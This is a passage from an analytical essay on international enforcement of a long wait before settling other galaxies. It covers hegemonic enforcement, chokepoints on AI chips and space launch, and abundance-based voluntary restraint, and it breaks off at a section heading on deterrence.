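Britain could coerce Portugal and Brazil, but it backed down when France or the United States resisted. Both suspected British patrols were a cover for controlling the seas. A dominant power enforcing a wait would face the same suspicion, and the states best able to launch a probe would probably also be the hardest to coerce.

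Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the slave trade, but this took decades. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols used over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Slave traders still took about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, 14 times the number freed. The campaign was still worthwhile because each captured ship spared the people on board, but a ban on intergalactic probes would fail if it were regularly violated for four decades.

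The treaties outlasted the original effort, as one would expect from Keohane's argument. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes them as one of the first international treaty regimes, which eventually covered parts of Europe, the Americas, Africa and the Arab world.

Britain's motives fit hegemonic stability theory less well, since it lost money by enforcing the ban. Kaufmann and Pape attribute its persistence mainly to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, many of whom believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. After 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, enough to decide close elections. In 1841 their movement helped bring down a government that wanted to end the tariff advantage of British colonial sugar over slave-grown imports. They failed to prevent the same change in 1846, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply. Enforcement by one hegemon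 can therefore depend on a minority of its voters.

### Whether a dominant power brings peace

Enforcing a rule on unwilling states may lead to war. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued that a world with one great power is both durable and peaceful, because no other state can hope to win a contest for leadership against it and weaker states do better by siding with it than by allying against it. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

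Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agrees that one dominant power rules out war between great powers, but argues that it makes other wars more likely. A small state that quarrels with the dominant power has no rival great power to protect it. It also can't be sure the dominant power will stay content with the existing order, so it may arm itself, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power withdraws instead, the remaining states may fight one another.

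Monteiro supports this with figures on "great-power years", each of which is one year in the life of one great power. The last column of the table is calculated from his data.

| Period | Great-power years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Average time between such wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 33 | 4 years |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 16% | 3 | 15 years |
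| 1990–2011, one great power | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

The 59% looks alarming partly because of how Monteiro counts. When there is only one great power, a year in which it is at war counts as 100%, whereas a year in which one of six great powers is at war counts as about 17%. Measured by the time between wars, the period after 1990 falls between the other two periods.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system began in the seventeenth century, whether measured by wars, deaths or the chance that a state is at war. He called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". But he conceded that his earlier argument had not covered wars involving minor powers, and that peace among the major powers also depended on the leading state choosing to stay involved.

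Wohlforth is more convincing than Monteiro on general peacefulness, but Monteiro's account of power matters more for humanity-wide restraint. Monteiro counts Russia, China and even North Korea as major powers because their nuclear weapons can deter the United States. The United States after 1990 was therefore too weak to stop every state from taking a forbidden step. Monteiro reserves "hegemon" for a power that controls the external behaviour of all other states, and restraint would need a power of roughly that strength.

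### What a long wait would ask of a hegemon

Such a power would also have to stay ahead for the whole wait. If a hegemon is three times as strong as its nearest rival, but the rival gains on it by 1% a year, the lead disappears in about 110 years. If the rival gains by only 0.1% a year, the lead lasts about 1,100 years, far less than the longer periods proposed for the reflection. AI could make leads much shorter. In an economy that doubled every year, a threefold lead would equal only 19 months of growth.

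The hegemon could protect its lead by limiting its rivals' growth. That would require much more interference than a ban on probes and give the rivals more reason to resist. The hegemon could instead keep growing as fast as possible, but then it would still have to compete during the wait.

The hegemon could also take the forbidden step itself, and no one could stop it. In the repeated game described earlier, very patient powers held back only if the chance of escaping punishment was low enough. For an unchallenged hegemon that chance, q, is close to 1, so the condition for restraint becomes R ≥ E, which means the hegemon holds back only if it values waiting at least as much as the prize.

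Britain offers some hope here, because no foreign power forced it to give up its own slave trade. Concern for its long-run reputation might also hold a hegemon back. Stone and colleagues describe the political scientist Joanne Gowa making this reply to the worry that hegemons have the most to gain from exploiting weaker nations. But a reputation is valuable only to a power that needs something from others, and a hegemon with an automated economy and army might not.

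### An interim coalition

A coalition might have the strength of a hegemon while giving its members ways to restrain one another. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have proposed such a coalition for developing AGI. Their proposal aims to avoid locking in major decisions and to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, though it was not designed to enforce a long reflection.

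One model for a coalition led by one power is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but chose to work with allies, largely to win support in the Cold War. Interim agreements signed in 1964 gave it 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped its share at 40%, and a US company gave up managing the system.

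Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the possibility of the first AGI project becoming a de facto world government strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Their votes would be weighted, and the weights would be fixed, because if votes depended on population, a country could seize control after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The governments would give countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to reduce their incentive to attack first.

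Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project with nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would hold 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. To be in good standing, an outsider would have to stop training the most advanced AI models. Countries that refused would lose access to all AI-related trade.

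Votes would follow equity, although companies could buy equity without getting votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block anything it disliked. Major decisions, including enforcement and changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The founders' combined 67% would barely meet the two-thirds threshold, so if one of them objected, the United States would need votes from other countries.

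Voting rules matter little if the strongest member can ignore them, so the plan adds physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches for shutting down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted AI model, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These checks resemble Deudney's rule that nobody may use the most dangerous means alone. They would be strongest before the project succeeded, because once members were running a very capable system, the United States might use it to disable the switches on its own territory or to build a replacement.

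Whether the coalition would be a hegemon or a singleton depends mainly on how large a lead AGI gave it. With a modest lead, it would be a group hegemon that could restrict trade and computing power but might have to yield to a nuclear-armed outsider, as Britain yielded to France and the United States. With a decisive strategic advantage, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense for as long as its members stayed together, though if its internal checks failed, the singleton would be the United States. Because the plan seeks at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, the coalition can fairly be called "a singleton in waiting" if AGI proves as powerful as its designers fear.

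The draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. That might be long enough for an AI-assisted reflection of a few years, but a longer one would depend on whatever replaced the coalition. Intelsat shows that a dominant power can keep a promise to renegotiate. But satellites never gave the United States the means to rule the other members, and it had to compete with the Soviet Union for their support. A coalition that had already won would have no such rival. Its smaller members would be safer if their control over the data centres lasted until the new agreement took effect, and if the treaty specified what would happen if negotiations failed.

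## The case for restraint through control of scarce inputs

A chokepoint is an input that a forbidden activity needs, that few actors control and that is hard to replace. Whoever controls a chokepoint can block the activity by withholding the input, without having to govern the countries that want it. The proposed AGI coalition, for example, would put half of its computing power outside the United States, where other members could switch it off.

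### What makes a chokepoint

How well control of a scarce input restrains an activity depends on five conditions. The activity must need the input, because withholding something optional only raises costs. Few actors must supply it, or a buyer refused by one will turn to another. Substitutes must be poor. Rivals must need a long time to build their own supply, since the control lasts only until they succeed. The supplier must be able to trace the input after selling it, or buyers could pass it on in secret.

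Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explained why a few states hold such positions in the world economy. They argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, and that states with legal authority over the hubs gain power over everyone who uses them. These states can watch what passes through the hubs (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power out by making countries depend on one another.

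A state also needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the companies at the hub. The United States and its allies have such institutions for the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers, so if they agree, they can both monitor the system and exclude others from it. On the internet, the United States can gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacks institutions that can make companies cut off another country. An enforcer of restraint would want to be able to monitor as well as exclude, because suppliers' order books might reveal a secret launch project before anyone had to refuse it parts.

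### Fissile material and AI chips

The oldest example is fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and enriching it takes equipment that few countries can build. Controls on these materials have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Advanced AI chips meet some of the five conditions as well as fissile material does, but meet others less well.

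| Condition | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, in amounts that physics sets | Yes, but a given AI system needs fewer each year |
| Concentrated | A limited number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | A few factories and equipment makers |
| Hard to replace | No substitute for a nuclear bomb | Older chips can do the same work less efficiently |
| Slow to reproduce | Years to build a plant | Years to build a factory, decades to develop a new process |
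| Traceable | Inspectors can weigh and measure it, though shielded uranium is hard to detect | Large data centres are easy to find, but single chips are not |

One advantage of controlling chips rather than weapons uranium is that chips wear out or become outdated within years, so buyers have to keep coming back. Weapons uranium stays usable for far longer than any proposed period of reflection. The main weakness of controlling chips is that better algorithms keep reducing the number a dangerous AI system requires, whereas a nuclear bomb needs fissile material however clever its design.

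### The chip supply chain in late 2026

The AI chip supply chain depends on very few companies at three points. ASML, a Dutch company, is the established supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at the speed they need. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) still describes the chain as extremely concentrated.

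The United States has used this concentration against China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would judge applications to sell them to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions, listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, include a cap on these exports at half the computing power shipped to US customers.

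Later in the year the government tightened control over chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported guidance from 31 May that sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries, such as Malaysia. But Chinese companies could still rent chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

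Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units (roughly 760 H200s) of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

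Renting out chips can strengthen a chokepoint, because the owner can end a rental but cannot easily take back a chip it has sold. Barnett therefore recommends steering small buyers towards cloud services. Whether this helps depends on the owner checking what customers do and answering to a government that will act.

These controls favor the United States and do not restrain American companies. They also changed direction within a year. A government enforcing a long wait would have to apply the same limits to itself and keep them in place through many elections.

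China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China and the United States then reached a truce. For a year, China suspended those rules and the United States suspended an extension of its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

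The truce shows that two powers can restrain each other's use of chokepoints. It is less encouraging for a ban on irreversible actions, because each side used its leverage to get the other's controls lifted. Two powers eager to settle other galaxies might likewise agree to lift their controls on each other, and then both launch.

### How governments could lose control

*The Closing Window* considers whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In his plan, governments would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that would make the limit less effective.

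Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose this option. He considers four reversible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody is tracking. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, new kinds of AI that need much less computing, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the public release of such a model, and the release of a model that can run and copy itself without human help.

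He cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, it would take only 100 in about six years at the slower rate, or in less than two at the faster rate. The chokepoint might therefore support a reflection of a few years, but not one of centuries unless governments also stopped research on better algorithms.

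Controlling scarce inputs loses much of its appeal if research must be stopped too. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, with rival states able to verify that this happens. These measures come much closer to governing people than refusing to sell chips does, and they would do little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Chip controls do even less to contain a model once it has been trained. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the result. The largest openly available models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. To control a model, governments therefore have to act before anyone trains it. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what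 a model will be able to do. He recommends acting early, partly because tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones and because states that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it begins.

### Access to space

After AGI, launch would be the most obvious chokepoint for settling other galaxies, because a probe built on Earth has to leave it. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its giant reusable rocket, is flying.

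That share of launch capacity would help the United States more in building an industry in space than in stopping a single probe. A rival with 1% of the world's launch capacity could not match American factories in orbit, but it could still launch a small probe that copied itself. To prevent that, the United States would have to destroy other countries' rockets.

Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate what it would cost a leader to keep others out of space. Under "soft lock-out", the leader occupies the best orbits and sites on the Moon, which would add only about 5–7% to the cost of a trillion-dollar presence in space. Under "hard lock-out", it uses force, which they imagine as satellites carrying interceptors that destroy rockets soon after take-off. Covering today's fixed launch sites this way would cost about $150–390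 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years.

Rivals could launch many rockets at once, shoot down the satellites or threaten war on Earth. The paper gives a 5% chance that activity in space would let the leader dominate everyone else, and an 85% chance that it would produce a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome.

Experience with missile defence is discouraging too. Lamb and Grego (2026) report in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seven decades. None of its systems has demonstrated that it could intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. A space rocket from a known site is an easier target than a salvo of missiles with decoys, but a ban on self-replicating probes would need interception nearly as reliable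 as a nuclear shield would. If interceptors stopped 95% of launches and a rival made 50 attempts, the chance of stopping all 50 would be only about 8%. The same system could still cripple a rival's space industry, which needs thousands of successful launches.

### A barrier of debris

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) considers a world that can't verify what rockets are carrying and so agrees to fill the Earth's orbits with debris as a barrier during a waiting period. It calls this "possible but very implausible".

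In its model, a rocket that would suffer C fatal collisions on average has a probability of e^(−C) of getting through. Today C is about 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, C might be 0.25, so 78% of rockets would still get through. Someone who deliberately spread millimetre-sized pellets could raise C much further. If C were 10, an even chance of at least one success would take about 15,000 launches.

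The paper says this would require about 6,000 tons of pellets, but its formula gives about 59,000. The discrepancy apparently comes from an error in converting kilograms to tons. At the paper's price of $1,000 per kilogram, launching 59,000 tons would cost about $59 billion, without counting losses or countermeasures. The estimate also assumes that every hit is fatal. A thin outer shield can break up small fragments before they reach the rocket, so the real requirement could be far higher.

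Debris has other drawbacks as a shared restraint. It spreads around the whole planet, so nobody could open a gap for approved launches, and it would destroy the satellites that inspectors use to check on one another. Debris in low orbits gradually falls back to Earth, so the powers would have to keep replacing it, although this also means launches could eventually resume if they stopped. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* adds that better ways of blocking launches may exist, since armed forces have probably studied how to hit missiles as they climb.

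### Energy and machines that copy themselves

Energy is a plausible chokepoint at first. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10^17 joules, about what the world now uses in eight hours. A power supply on that scale would be hard to hide on Earth. But sunlight is available throughout the inner solar system, so energy would stop being scarce for anyone with enough solar collectors in space.

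Machines that can copy themselves are even harder to control, because this kind of control requires an input that is slow to reproduce. If each machine made one copy a year, a single machine could become about a million in 20 years. Forethought borrows Ord's word "totipotent" for a system that can sustain itself and eventually do anything humanity on Earth could do. Once one totipotent craft had left Earth, controlling launches would no longer stop its owner.

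The powers could deliberately preserve a chokepoint. For example, they might allow factories on the Moon that make everything except their own chips, and keep chipmaking on Earth under inspection. Without new chips from Earth, the factories could not multiply for long. This would work only while chips were harder to make than the factories' other parts, and an AI capable of designing such a factory might also find a way to make the chips.

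### Substitution

Restricting a scarce input gives the other side a reason to develop another source. When China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China has responded to American chip controls by trying to build its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

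Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as others filled the gaps in a network. Farrell and Newman think hubs last longer. The Japanese case suggests that both views are partly right, since substitution happened but Japan still bought most of its rare earths from China ten years later.

AI could shorten that delay. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a process that would have taken 20 years might take two. A controller could slow the search for substitutes by using its chokepoint only against irreversible actions and never in trade disputes. Rivals that wanted to launch would still look for substitutes, but everyone else would have little reason to fund them.

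### The controller's own power

A country that can stop others from launching probes can usually demand other things as well. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the benefit of such a position as a "bargaining advantage", and the country need not use it only to enforce the ban. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". A controller with enough of this leverage is a hegemon, even if it never uses military force abroad.

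Space could deepen the dependence. Moalem (2026) writes in *Spacepower without ownership* that most states now fight using space infrastructure they do not control. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary announced that the United States had weapons in orbit but declined to say what kind or how many (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026, *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*). Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock rivals out of space but refrain from using them. Other countries would have to rely on that restraint, and none could lock out the United States.

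A union like Deudney's, in which several members each control a part that every launch needs, would avoid having a single controller. Adding more necessary parts under separate control strengthens the restraint, but adding suppliers of the same part weakens it. Suppose three powers each make a different part, and each has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of giving in to a power that wants to launch. If one of the three wants to launch, it needs both of the others to give in, which has a 1% chance. If all three instead make the same part, an outsider needs only one of them to give in, which has a 27% chance.

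The chip supply chain already somewhat resembles a system in which several powers can each withhold an essential input, since it depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. But the United States applies its export controls to many foreign-made products that rely on American technology, so companies in several countries may have to follow one government's decision. To hold an independent veto, each power would need legal as well as physical control of its input.

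Each power would also have to stay dependent on the others. With AGI, any of them might learn to make the parts it lacks, perhaps only to protect its economy from a cut-off. The treaty would therefore have to forbid members from making one another's parts, and inspectors would have to look for banned factories long before anyone assembled a probe.

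## The case for voluntary restraint when there is plenty for all

Inspectors would have an easier job if few powers wanted to launch a probe. Some writers expect technology to make everyone so rich that fighting over the future would be foolish and they would lose almost nothing by waiting to divide it. Powers that saw this might choose to hold back.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler asked what would change if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He hopes for outcomes that leave almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off, which he calls "Paretotopian" after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

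His later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares a world of fixed resources with worlds that grow by half or a thousandfold. The table applies this comparison to two powers that each start with half of all resources, and shows each power's resources as a multiple of its starting amount.

| Total resources | Either power, after an even split | A power that takes 90% | The power left with 10% |
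|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Up by half | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Up a thousandfold | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

Drexler assumes that utility, meaning how much resources are worth to their owner, is logarithmic. Each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. When the total grows by half, a power that takes 90% gains about two and a half times as much utility as it would from an even split. When the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% gains it only about 9% more utility than an even split would.

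Trying to take a larger share therefore stops being worth much risk. Suppose a failed attempt to take 90% leaves a power where it started. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worthwhile even with a 59% chance of failure, but if the total grows a thousandfold, it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is no more than 8%. Drexler thinks logarithmic utility may even overstate the temptation, because most people on $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He adds that the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if decision-makers understand it in advance.

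### Half of everything, or a gamble for all of it

Suppose the resources within reach are 10^20 times what a power needs for subsistence. It can have half for certain, or gamble on getting everything and be left with subsistence if it loses. With logarithmic utility, it should gamble only if its chance of winning, p, satisfies

p × log(10^20) > log(0.5 × 10^20), which gives p > 19.7/20, or about 98.5%

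With linear utility, where twice the resources are worth twice as much, it should gamble whenever p is above about 50%.

The figure of 10^20 is modest by astronomical standards. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the stars in all the galaxies humanity could ever affect emit about 4 × 10^46 watts. Ten billion human bodies use about 10^12 watts, so the starlight alone is some 10^34 times what they need for subsistence. However, Ord thinks it very unclear whether a civilisation could capture most of what is there.

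The gamble stays unattractive even to a power with a small share, provided its utility is logarithmic.

| Share it can have for certain | Chance of winning it needs: logarithmic | Chance of winning it needs: linear |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 98.5% | 50% |
| A tenth | 95% | 10% |
| A thousandth | 85% | 0.1% |
| One ten-billionth | 50% | 1 in 10 billion |

When there is plenty for all, a power that expects only a thousandth of the total still holds back unless it is 85% sure of winning. In the repeated game with linear payoffs, by contrast, a promised share did little to deter a small power.

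These figures depend on how badly the loser fares. If the winner would keep nine-tenths of everything and leave the loser a tenth, a power with logarithmic utility would risk a guaranteed half whenever its chance of winning was above about 73%. A reputation for mercy could therefore make a contest more likely.

### What a year of waiting costs

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. The estimate comes from geometry. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This limit, the reachability horizon, shrinks by about one light year every year. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

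Each year of delay would lose about three galaxies out of roughly 20 billion. A delay of 100 million years would lose about 2% of them, and a billion years about 20%. Ord points out that a year's delay makes up for the loss if it raises the chance of success, or the speed of the spacecraft, by one part in five billion.

This half of the case for patience does not depend on logarithmic utility. Even a power with linear values, which values every galaxy equally, should accept a million-year delay if the delay raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 1 in 5,000. Linear values give it a reason to fight over shares, but not a reason to hurry if everyone else is waiting too.

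The estimate leaves out several drawbacks. Alien civilisations may also be expanding and could settle galaxies that humanity would otherwise have reached. Some people also want to see the benefits in their own lifetimes.

Ord also assumes that dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe, has a constant density. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory of cosmology, which makes the same assumption. Ord expects roughly similar limits if dark energy thins out slowly as space expands. If its density grew, the expansion might tear the universe apart in a finite time, and waiting would mean losing more.

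The most serious omission is competition. If everybody waits, humanity loses one part in five billion each year to expansion. But a power that waits while a rival launches could lose whatever the rival takes, which may be nearly everything. A 0.1% yearly risk of that would be five million times as large as the loss from expansion. A power can therefore expect to lose little by waiting only if it trusts the others to wait.

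### Making a deal before anyone knows who will win

Powers could build some of that trust by agreeing in advance how to share the resources. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that they should do so while each still fears losing. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have logarithmic utility. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1.

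If the odds are even, the gamble is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 10^(4 × 0.5) = 100 units. Each would therefore accept any share above 1% of the total, which leaves 98% to bargain over. This surplus shrinks as the odds shift in one side's favor.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Surplus to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
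| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

An even split suits both sides as long as the leader's chance is below about 92%.

Forethought shows that delaying a deal reduces the surplus on average. Suppose the odds are even now, but a breakthrough next year will give one side a 95% chance of winning. The surplus will then fall from 98% to 37%, whichever side makes the breakthrough. Even a side that is already ahead can gain by signing early, because the weaker side can offer it a larger share in return. But the side that pulls ahead may later want to break the deal, and Forethought is only "more hopeful than not" that powers could enforce one.

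The drawback for a long reflection is that the powers would make an enormous decision before thinking it through. Forethought compares the danger to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

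Forethought suggests several safeguards. Society could forbid anyone to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, or the parties could let a future AI model cancel a deal that it judged badly conceived. The parties could also limit the deal to ownership and leave open what each owner does with its share. Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether they could agree only on general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them, in a reply to Forethought and finm's forum summary of the proposal, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026).

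A deal that only divides ownership of the galaxies would rule out fewer options than a deal about how to use them. But it would still settle who gets to decide how they are used, and a treaty between two powers would leave out everyone else. A safer version might guarantee each party a minimum share and leave the rest undivided until the period of reflection ends. If each party's utility is logarithmic in its resources, a modest guarantee would remove most of the fear of losing.

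### Values that never run out of uses

The case against gambling is much weaker for anyone whose values are linear in resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives examples of such values that need not be altruistic. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to their own image.

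Abundance may make such values matter more. People spend first on wants they can satisfy quickly, then on wants they can't. Suppose a ruler's utility is log₁₀(r) + r/10^15, where r is resources as a multiple of subsistence. At a million times subsistence, the second term is a billionth, too small to notice. At 10^20 it is 100,000, while the first term is only 20. A ruler who had always seemed easy to satisfy would now take the gamble at slightly better than even odds.

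Powers with linear values can still have reason to share. If a war had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a linear power would prefer a guaranteed half unless it had at least a 56% chance of winning if the war didn't kill everyone. A stronger power might still accept a share that matched its odds.

Trade can also help when values differ. In one example from *Convergence and Compromise*, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies. Both sides get nearly everything they want. The utilitarians give up one galaxy, which is about what the expansion of the universe puts out of reach every four months.

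Two groups with linear values may have much less to offer each other. If each wants to fill the universe with worship of a different god, every galaxy that goes to one is a loss to the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that better thinking with AI's help might make linear views more common, which would worsen this problem.

### Status and security

Some goods stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. If two rulers each want to own more galaxies than the other, they cannot both succeed. Drexler thinks abundance could somewhat reduce rivalry over status, but he concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

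Security raises a similar difficulty. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state worries when a partner gains more than it does, because the partner may use the difference against it later. He expressed a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the gap between them matters to the state. In the thousandfold case above, the power left with 10% gets 200 and its partner gets 1,800. It would reject this division whenever k is above 1/8, despite becoming 200 times richer. Making both payoffs a thousand times larger doesn't help, because the gap grows in proportion. An equal division removes the problem at any level of wealth.

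Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that states' worries about others gaining more from a deal matter most when there are only two states. When there are more, a state that refuses a profitable deal may fall behind the states that accept it. If he is right, abundance would ease rivalry more among many powers than between two.

A wait that binds every power equally need not open a gap between them, so even a power that cares only about its rank could support it. But that power would have a strong motive to defect if it thought it could get a head start. Drexler believes that stable defences are possible even when resources are very unequal, which would make k small, but he defers the explanation in his essay. His case for voluntary restraint depends heavily on this claim.

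### Threats

Abundance also increases what people can threaten to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

A few such threats could spoil a rich future on views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and the harm from each unit counted 100 times as much as the good from a unit well spent, the harm would outweigh the good from the other 99%. Anyone able to launch a probe could also demand payment for continuing to wait, and paying might encourage others to acquire the same ability.

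OscarD, another commenter on Forethought and finm's summary, thinks two independent camps would run too great a risk of threats, war and wasteful competition. He would prefer that the United States and China build one superintelligence together, with each side having some influence over what it does. That would probably be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so on his view abundance is a reason for rivals to agree to create one.

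### Who would still need restraining

Suppose 200 actors could launch a probe. If scarcity tempted half of them to launch one, the other 100 would face 100 potential defectors and could hardly trust one another. If abundance reduced that share to 1%, there would be about two potential defectors. Up to 198 others would have little reason to fight among themselves and good reason to help police those few.

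The chance that none of the 200 was tempted would still be only about 13%. The few who were tempted would probably have linear values, a hunger for power or a conviction that waiting is wrong, and a larger share might not satisfy them. Since one launch could be enough to end the wait, the others would still need a way to stop anyone who tried.

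## Can deterrence reach an actor who has left or won?

If abundance persuaded most powers to wait, they would still have to deter the rest. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation after a forbidden act, as the law threatens burglars with prison. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as a strong lock does. Punishment works only if the others can still hurt the offender afterwards. An offender could avoid it by going too far away for anyone to follow, or by becoming so dominant that nobody on Earth could resist. Either would raise q, the chance of escape in the repeated game.

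### Chasing a runaway

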